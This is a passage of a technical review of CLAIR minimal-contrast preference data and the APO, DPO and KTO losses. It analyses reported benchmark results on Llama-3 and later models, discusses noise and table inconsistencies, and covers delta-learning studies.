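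*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also provides evidence that quality matters. It varied the quality of chosen and rejected responses separately and found that the quality of the chosen responses had the larger effect. Its theory also predicts that DPO behaves much like supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses if those stay fixed while the model keeps generating new rejected ones. This prediction does not apply directly to CLAIR, which samples its rejected responses only once, before training, but it is still a reason to check the quality of the revisions as well as their similarity to the original responses.

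*AIR* (2025) compared pairs with small, moderate and large score gaps, using scores from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and found that a moderate gap of 2 or 3 points worked best. High-scoring chosen responses also helped, as did pairing one on-policy response with one off-policy response. CLAIR resembles this mixture because it pairs the target model's answer with another model's edit of it. However, a score gap doesn't measure edit size, since a one-word correction can turn a wrong answer into a right one.

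Preference data can also be useful without close contrast between responses. Geng and colleagues obtained strong gains from pairs whose responses often differed greatly on the surface.

### Earlier and later revision data

Revision had been used before CLAIR was introduced in 2024. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2022 method, a language model revises answers to make them safer according to a written list of principles. Meta used human edits in developing its Llama 3.1 models. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues acknowledge both, but say that Meta's process seems to aim for larger quality differences rather than minimal contrast. Their contribution was to ask for small changes and study how the contrast affects training.

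The closest later counterpart is *StageWell*, in which Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) build a dataset of Chinese emotional-support conversations by repairing specific defects. They divide a supportive conversation into six stages, from building trust to a closing summary, and check replies from fine-tuned models for safety, quality and fit with the current stage. A reply with a defect, such as giving advice too early, becomes the rejected response, and a rewrite that repairs the defect for the same conversation and stage becomes the chosen one. This gave 1,849 pairs. Rejected replies averaged 46 characters and chosen ones 44, so the repairs did not favor longer replies.

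Supervised fine-tuning raised average quality across four models from 2.67 to 3.82 on a five-point scale, and DPO on these pairs then raised it to 3.99. Wang and colleagues used the same criteria to find defects and to score the trained models, which favors their method. They did not compare targeted repairs with free rewrites. They note that such pairs may cover a narrower range of preferences than open-ended comparisons.

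The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a different use of CLAIR in a released model family. To build a preference dataset of about 700,000 conversations, the developers sampled five answers per prompt from their own model, added existing reference responses, and had a jury of language models pick the best and worst. For instruction-following data, they then used CLAIR to revise the best response. This improves the chosen response, but the pair lacks minimal contrast because the rejected response is a separate answer, not the draft that was revised.

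Some teams do the reverse of CLAIR and make a good response worse. *VaPR* (2025) does this for models that answer questions about images, and keeps the rejected response close to the chosen one in style and length even when responses exceed 100 tokens. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (2026) applies the idea to image generation. It finds the visually important regions of a real picture, has a weaker model redraw them, and discards pairs in which the damage is negligible. CLAIR has no such filter, so a revision that improves almost nothing can stay in the data.

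The CLAIR notebook's code also recognizes a label for a "worsened" student solution, although the paper reports no experiment with such solutions. Worsening an answer on purpose makes it easy to control what is wrong, but the target model might never make the planted mistakes. CLAIR instead uses rejected responses with mistakes that the target model actually made.

*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) makes pairs by revising answers to be either better or worse. A reward model identifies an answer's strengths or weaknesses, another model rewrites the answer to degrade the strengths or correct the weaknesses, and a judge model checks the resulting pair. Even with this check, purely synthetic pairs had an accuracy of only 83%, compared with 92% for pairs that included real user behavior. The synthetic group also includes pairs made by sampling several answers, so the 83% does not measure rewriting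 alone. Still, it suggests that CLAIR would benefit from checking whether each revision actually improves the answer.

### Doing without a stronger reviser

In the form D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested, CLAIR needs a reviser stronger than the model being trained. The reviser also has to write a whole answer for every pair, while a judge only gives a verdict after its reasoning. The data-generation library distilabel has a ready-made CLAIR task, and its documentation page, *Contrastive Learning From AI Revisions (CLAIR)*, shows the task running with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Using an openly available reviser like this one avoids dependence on a closed model, but the reviser is still much larger than an 8-billion-parameter target.

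Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SPaR*, went further and had models refine their own failures. They give the example of a request for a story that ends with a given sentence. Two independent samples might retell *Little Red Riding Hood* and *Hansel and Gretel*, and the difference in plot would obscure whether each story ended correctly. In *SPaR*, one copy of a model answers and a second copy judges the answer. If the answer fails the instructions, the second copy searches a tree of possible refinements until it finds one that it judges correct. The failed answer and its correction form a pair for DPO.

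After three rounds of SPaR with 10,000 prompts each, Llama-3-8B-Instruct surpassed GPT-4-Turbo's average of 81.3% on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check. SPaR also beat other self-improvement methods in every round, but those methods differ from it in more than how similar the paired answers are. Cheng and colleagues first trained the smaller models on a stronger model's answers, judgments and minimal corrections. Only Llama-3-70B-Instruct took both roles without this training.

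A fixed set of strong revisions may also become less useful as the target model improves. *From Generic Empathy to Personalized Emotional Support* (2025) kept a model's first answers as the rejected responses and compared chosen responses from humans, GPT-4 and the model's own refinement. Self-refined responses gave smaller gains at first but continued to improve the model over successive rounds. The fixed human and GPT-4 responses limited further progress. CLAIR could adapt by sampling new answers from the improved model and revising those, but this would require calling the reviser again in every round.

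## Results on Llama-3 and in later models

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each of their four datasets with each of five losses: DPO, KTO-pair, APO-zero, APO-down, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the chosen responses. Each of the 20 runs lasted 18 epochs, and the team scored a checkpoint from every epoch on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of hard questions in which GPT-3.5-turbo is used to check the model's answers against known ones. They preferred this benchmark because it is cheap and ranks models much as human voters on Chatbot Arena do (a rank correlation of 0.96). They used the June and August 2024 versions, which have different questions. Before this training, the model scored 41.45% on the June version and 40.5% on the August version.

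The tables give the gain in points over the untrained model, first at the best of the 18 checkpoints and then averaged over all 18.

| June version | Off-policy judge | On-policy judge | CLAIR | Stronger Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.10 / −0.74 | 4.00 / 0.56 | 0.55 / −1.68 | −5.00 / −6.94 |
| KTO-pair | −1.00 / −2.89 | 2.45 / −0.51 | 2.15 / 0.79 | −1.20 / −5.21 |
| SFT | −1.95 / −1.63 | 0.65 / −0.91 | 0.95 / −1.63 | 2.45 / 0.49 |
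| APO-zero | 0.80 / −1.99 | 4.65 / 0.02 | 7.65 / 2.93 | −1.70 / −2.72 |
| APO-down | 2.70 / 0.64 | 3.65 / 1.60 | −1.05 / −5.22 | −6.50 / −12.51 |

| August version | Off-policy judge | On-policy judge | CLAIR | Stronger Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4.30 / 2.85 | 5.20 / 2.71 | 5.05 / 2.77 | −3.10 / −4.40 |
| KTO-pair | 4.05 / 1.18 | 5.05 / 1.13 | 4.65 / 2.92 | 2.25 / 0.50 |
| SFT | 2.85 / 0.42 | 4.20 / 2.55 | 2.70 / 0.92 | 5.05 / 2.73 |
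| APO-zero | 4.65 / 1.26 | 5.35 / 2.19 | 5.95 / 4.39 | −4.85 / −12.02 |
| APO-down | 4.80 / 3.52 | 4.25 / 3.06 | −1.20 / −3.61 | 1.65 / 0.16 |

These figures are from the journal version. In the preprint, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues reported the same June numbers for SFT on CLAIR as for SFT on the on-policy data, 0.65 and −0.91, which looks like a copying error. In the journal version, the June maximum for SFT on off-policy data is still lower than the average, which is impossible. The August results for APO-zero and APO-down on Stronger Preferred also look swapped, because the June and August results come from the same checkpoints, yet the run that collapsed is APO-down in June and APO-zero in August. In the other 19 runs, the average gain is higher in August than in June.

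### Which loss suited which data

CLAIR with APO-zero has the highest maximum and average scores of all 20 runs on both versions of the benchmark. Its gain of 7.65 points closes 45% of the 17-point gap to GPT-4-turbo. On the same pairs, DPO gained at most 0.55 points on the June version, and APO-down stayed below the untrained model at every checkpoint on both versions. The APO-down result is the clearest support for the rule on choosing a variant, since lowering the likelihood of good revisions made the model worse.

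The rule also predicts that APO-down will win on the off-policy data, where weaker models wrote most of the chosen responses. APO-down did have the highest maximum and average scores on both versions, though it led DPO by only 0.5 to 1.6 points. On the on-policy data, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues count APO-zero as the winner because it has the highest maximum, but APO-down has the highest average on both versions. Under the rule, the choice should matter less here, and these results do not establish which variant is better.

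The paper says that APO "consistently outperforms less controllable objectives". This is true of the better APO variant on three of the four datasets, judged by its best checkpoint. But APO had two runs per dataset while DPO had one, and on CLAIR the unsuitable APO variant did worse than every other loss. All the preference losses also used the same β and learning rate, which may have suited some of them better than others.

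Stronger Preferred is the exception. Its chosen responses come from GPT-4-turbo, so the rule recommends APO-zero, but in June every preference loss left the model worse than before at every checkpoint. SFT on the same chosen responses gained 2.45 points, so they were worth imitating. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues conclude that training with the preference losses picked up on irrelevant differences between the two models' answers, and that the closer contrast in CLAIR is a major reason for its success. The results fit this explanation and show that the rule is incomplete, because it accounts for how good the chosen response is but not for its other differences from the rejected one.

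The runs rank differently on the second benchmark, AlpacaEval with a correction for answer length. Because it is expensive, the team evaluated only the two checkpoints from each run that scored best on MixEval-Hard, and averaged their results. APO-down on on-policy pairs gained the most, 7.63 points, followed by SFT on Stronger Preferred at 6.99. APO-zero on CLAIR gained 5.08. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues question the length correction, which is unreliable for a model that always writes longer answers than the baseline. But length hardly explains this ranking, since answers grew by 386 characters in the APO-down run and by 520 in the CLAIR run.

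SFT on CLAIR lengthened answers by an average of 6,108 characters, and SFT on the off-policy data lengthened them by 12,669, which suggests that these models often failed to stop. SFT may therefore be a weaker baseline in these two columns than it should be.

### Noise and the best of 18 checkpoints

The June version has 988 questions, so a score near 45% has a standard error of about 1.6 points from the choice of questions alone. For the difference between two models, the standard error can reach about 2.2 points. The gain of 7.65 points is much larger than that, but picking the best of 18 checkpoints inflates it, because the top score partly reflects luck on these questions. Choosing the checkpoint on one version and reporting its score on the other would give a less inflated estimate.

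The averages avoid this problem. On average, APO-zero on CLAIR gains 2.93 points in June and 4.39 in August, or 3.66 over the two versions. The next best run, APO-down with on-policy pairs, averages 2.33. APO-zero on CLAIR still comes first, but by a much smaller margin than the headline result suggests.

Its lead over DPO on the same pairs is less stable. Although the checkpoints are the same, the lead shrinks from 7.1 points in June to 0.9 in August by maximum, and from 4.6 to 1.6 by average. Comparing losses within one version at least avoids errors in the starting score, because every gain is measured from the same score. If the untrained model happened to score too high in June or too low in August, that alone would make all the August gains look larger.

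The paper also gives standard deviations, such as 1.98 points for APO-zero on CLAIR in June. These measure how much the score varied between checkpoints of a single run. They don't measure how much it would vary between training runs with different random seeds, which we would need to know to compare losses.

About half of the best CLAIR model's 7.65-point gain on MixEval-Hard came from trivia questions. MixEval-Hard draws its questions from older benchmarks, including 267 from TriviaQA. On these, the model's score rose from 34.3% to 49.2%, or about 40 more correct answers. On the other 721 questions, the gain was about 5 points. Pairs made from unrelated prompts are unlikely to have taught the model so many new facts. More probably, it became better at stating facts it had already learned, or at wording them in a way that GPT-3.5-turbo marked as correct.

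On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the same model fell from 43.7% to 39.0%. With 231 questions, chance could explain a drop of this size, but MMLU scores also fell for the best model on each of the other three datasets. On DROP, a reading comprehension test, the best models from the two judge datasets scored over 64%, against 58.7% for the CLAIR model.

### Paired and unpaired runs

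The runs with unpaired APO-zero offer an indirect check on the noise. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues do not make the following comparison themselves; it is an inference from the loss formula and the published scores.

APO-zero has a separate term for each response, so splitting every pair into two labeled responses changes the expected gradient only by a constant factor, which RMSProp largely cancels. Paired and unpaired training should therefore give similar models.

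| Dataset | Paired, June | Unpaired, June | Paired, August | Unpaired, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 7.65 / 2.93 | 1.40 / −1.49 | 5.95 / 4.39 | 3.20 / 1.13 |
| On-policy judge | 4.65 / 0.02 | 4.35 / 1.31 | 5.35 / 2.19 | 5.60 / 3.92 |
| Off-policy judge | 0.80 / −1.99 | −0.40 / −3.67 | 4.65 / 1.26 | 4.35 / 0.66 |
| Stronger Preferred | −1.70 / −2.72 | −2.70 / −4.57 | −4.85 / −12.02 | 2.95 / 0.50 |

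On three datasets, the best gains of the paired and unpaired runs differ by at most 1.2 points, excluding the August result for Stronger Preferred, which looks swapped. But on CLAIR, the unpaired run's best gain in June was only 1.40 points, 6.25 less than the paired run's.

Batch composition could explain the gap. When both responses to a prompt are in the same batch, the gradients for their shared text largely cancel. Once the pairs are split, the two responses are usually in different batches, which makes each update noisier. This should matter most when the responses are similar, as in CLAIR. But on-policy pairs are nearly as similar and show no gap. KTO also did better on single responses from CLAIR than KTO-pair did on the pairs, with a maximum of 3.75 against 2.15 in June and 5.80 against 4.65 in August.

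The number of steps could also explain the difference, although it would apply to all four datasets and only CLAIR shows a large difference. If a batch held 16 single responses instead of 16 pairs, the unpaired run made twice as many updates, each from half as much text.

This leaves ordinary variation between runs as a serious possibility. If two runs with the same expected gradient can differ by 6 points, part of the 7.1-point lead over DPO in June could also be due to chance. Repeating the CLAIR runs with several random seeds would show whether it was.

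### SmolLM3 and other comparisons of losses

Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (July 2025) describes a widely available 3-billion-parameter model that can answer directly or reason first. The developers trained it with APO after SFT. For direct answers, they used the preference data from Tülu 3, an open model with a published recipe. For reasoning, they paired chosen responses from Qwen3-32B with rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B.

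Hugging Face reports that APO was more stable than DPO and scored higher in internal tests, but gives no figures and does not name the variant. Under the rule, APO-zero would be the choice for the reasoning pairs, since a model ten times larger wrote the chosen responses. These pairs are far from minimally contrastive, because two models answered independently. If the internal tests are right, APO can be useful without CLAIR-style data.

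The most detailed later comparison comes from speech. Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, trained models that produce speech as a sequence of tokens, so the same losses apply. Expert speech was the chosen response and the model's own output the rejected one, much as in Stronger Preferred. For the 300-million-parameter model CosyVoice with real recordings as the expert, the results were:

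| Loss | β | Word errors, LibriTTS | Word errors, SEED | Change in expert log-likelihood per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 3.87% | 4.27% | 0 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 4.59% | 6.33% | −0.348 |
| DPO | 0.01 | 29.78% | 63.02% | −3.473 |
| APO-zero | 0.1 | 3.73% | 3.70% | +0.083 |
| APO-zero | 0.01 | 3.77% | 3.77% | +0.056 |

At β = 0.1, APO-zero raised the likelihood of 99.8% of the expert recordings tested, while DPO raised the likelihood of none. This is direct evidence that APO-zero can move the chosen likelihood in the intended direction. APO-zero was also far less sensitive to β. But Vu and colleagues got equally good results from Noise Contrastive Alignment (NCA), which also treats the chosen and rejected responses separately, so the advantage is not specific to APO.

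A higher chosen likelihood did not always mean better speech, either. When a speech synthesizer supplied the expert examples, DPO lowered their likelihood but reduced word errors on LibriTTS to 3.27%, about the same as APO-zero's 3.32%. When real recordings were the expert examples for a second model, GPT-SoVITS, APO-zero raised their likelihood, but word errors on LibriTTS rose from 9.50% to 11.78%, and DPO did worse still, at 18.12%. Each result comes from a single run, so the small differences mean little.

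For text, Yao and colleagues found no advantage for APO-zero over DPO. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and measured AlpacaEval win rates of 34.02% for APO-zero and 34.41% for DPO, with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. The model scored 32.92% before this training, so the gain from either loss was less than one standard deviation and hard to distinguish from no effect. Their variant, APO-hinge-zero, reached 36.02%, which is 2 points above APO-zero, or slightly more than one standard deviation.

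*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) reports a more practical benefit. In early experiments on teaching a model new words, DPO lowered the likelihood of both responses until the generated text degenerated. Training was much more stable with a variant the paper calls APO-up, which keeps the DPO loss and adds a term that rewards a higher likelihood for the chosen response. Unlike APO-zero, this variant adds an anchor without removing DPO's logarithm, which suggests that the anchor itself caused the improvement. However, the paper only remarks on the stability and gives no scores.

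### Delta learning and Olmo 3

Research on weak preference data is relevant to both the rule and minimal contrast. Geng and colleagues proposed the delta learning hypothesis, which holds that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even if it already writes better responses than both. In their main test, they trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT with DPO to prefer answers from Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct over those from the 1.5-billion-parameter version. They labeled the larger model's answer as chosen, without using a judge.

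The model's average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training instead on the original Tülu 3 preference data, with answers from much stronger models and labels from GPT-4o, raised it to 63.0. Even pairs whose chosen responses came from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which scores 11.4 points below the model being trained, raised the average to 59.3.

The rule would recommend APO-down for chosen responses that weak. Geng and colleagues tested DPO and SimPO but report no APO run in these comparisons, so APO-down might have done better. Still, DPO alone was enough for the model to improve by training on weak chosen responses, as in their UltraFeedback test. This is less surprising given that DPO's rewards in the Llama-3 experiments ended up close to APO-down's.

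Geng and colleagues also found that DPO made the model worse in two of 21 combinations of Qwen models. In both, the chosen responses came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. The likelihood of both responses fell during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was unlearning behavior better than its own. APO-zero would keep the chosen response from becoming less likely, but it would still lower the likelihood of a rejected response that is also better than the model's own answers. The rule for choosing between APO variants ignores the quality of the rejected response, and neither variant raises the likelihood of both responses.

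Results improved with the quality gap until it reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then leveled off. This matters for minimal contrast because a revision that barely improves an answer could leave a smaller gap, however similar the two texts are.

*Olmo 3* (2025) applied the idea to a large open model. When further training the model to imitate the best available reasoning examples no longer helped, the developers paired these examples with much worse ones and trained with DPO. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which reuses the data, says the better responses came from Qwen3-32B and the worse ones from Qwen3-0.6B. Responses from Qwen3-32B are not weak for a 7-billion-parameter model, so Olmo 3 is stronger evidence that a large quality gap helps than that weak data suffices. SmolLM3's developers also used reasoning pairs from these two models, but trained with APO. Comparing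 DPO and APO directly on these pairs would help show how much the choice of loss matters.

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis on mathematical reasoning with Nemotron-8B. DPO worked about as well on pairs from two weak models as on verified answers from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. When the source of rejected answers stayed fixed, a stronger source of chosen answers brought little further gain in mathematics but steady gains in science and programming. In preliminary tests, DPO also consistently beat KTO, which is closely related to unpaired APO-zero.

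In another experiment, Lee and colleagues varied whether the chosen and rejected solutions were correct. All four combinations, including wrong solutions preferred over right ones, raised the model's average in mathematics from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. A small gain after preference tuning is therefore weak evidence that the model learned the preference in the labels.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) present the strongest challenge to single-source pairs in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They trained OLMo2-1B-SFT on its original preference data, in which a judge ranked answers from many models, and the model's average score on four benchmarks rose by 4.80 points. When they replaced the answers with those of one larger and one smaller model, the average changed by −0.14 points across the model pairs they tried. This conflicts with the Tülu result,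 and the reason is not yet clear.

Their explanation is that fixed sources leave clues to the label. Suppose a share p_c of chosen responses and a share p_r of rejected ones have some stylistic feature, such as a bulleted list. Guessing the label from this feature alone is right with probability

½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|

If 70% of chosen and 30% of rejected responses contain a list, guessing whether a response was chosen by checking for a list is right 70% of the time, and more data does not make this less reliable. For two of their model pairs, Curci and colleagues trained a simple classifier on formatting features of answers to math problems. It separated chosen from rejected answers with an AUROC of 83% for one pair (50% is chance) and perfectly for the other. Drawing answers from nine models without a judge improved the average for three of the four models they trained, but the gains were much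 smaller than those from the judged data.

Stronger Preferred and CLAIR both have fixed sources, but a CLAIR revision that keeps the draft's layout brings p_c closer to p_r for every feature it doesn't change. This is a more specific reason for minimal contrast than general similarity, and it can be tested with a classifier given only the formatting. If the classifier can distinguish the revisions from the drafts, the reviser is changing too much style.
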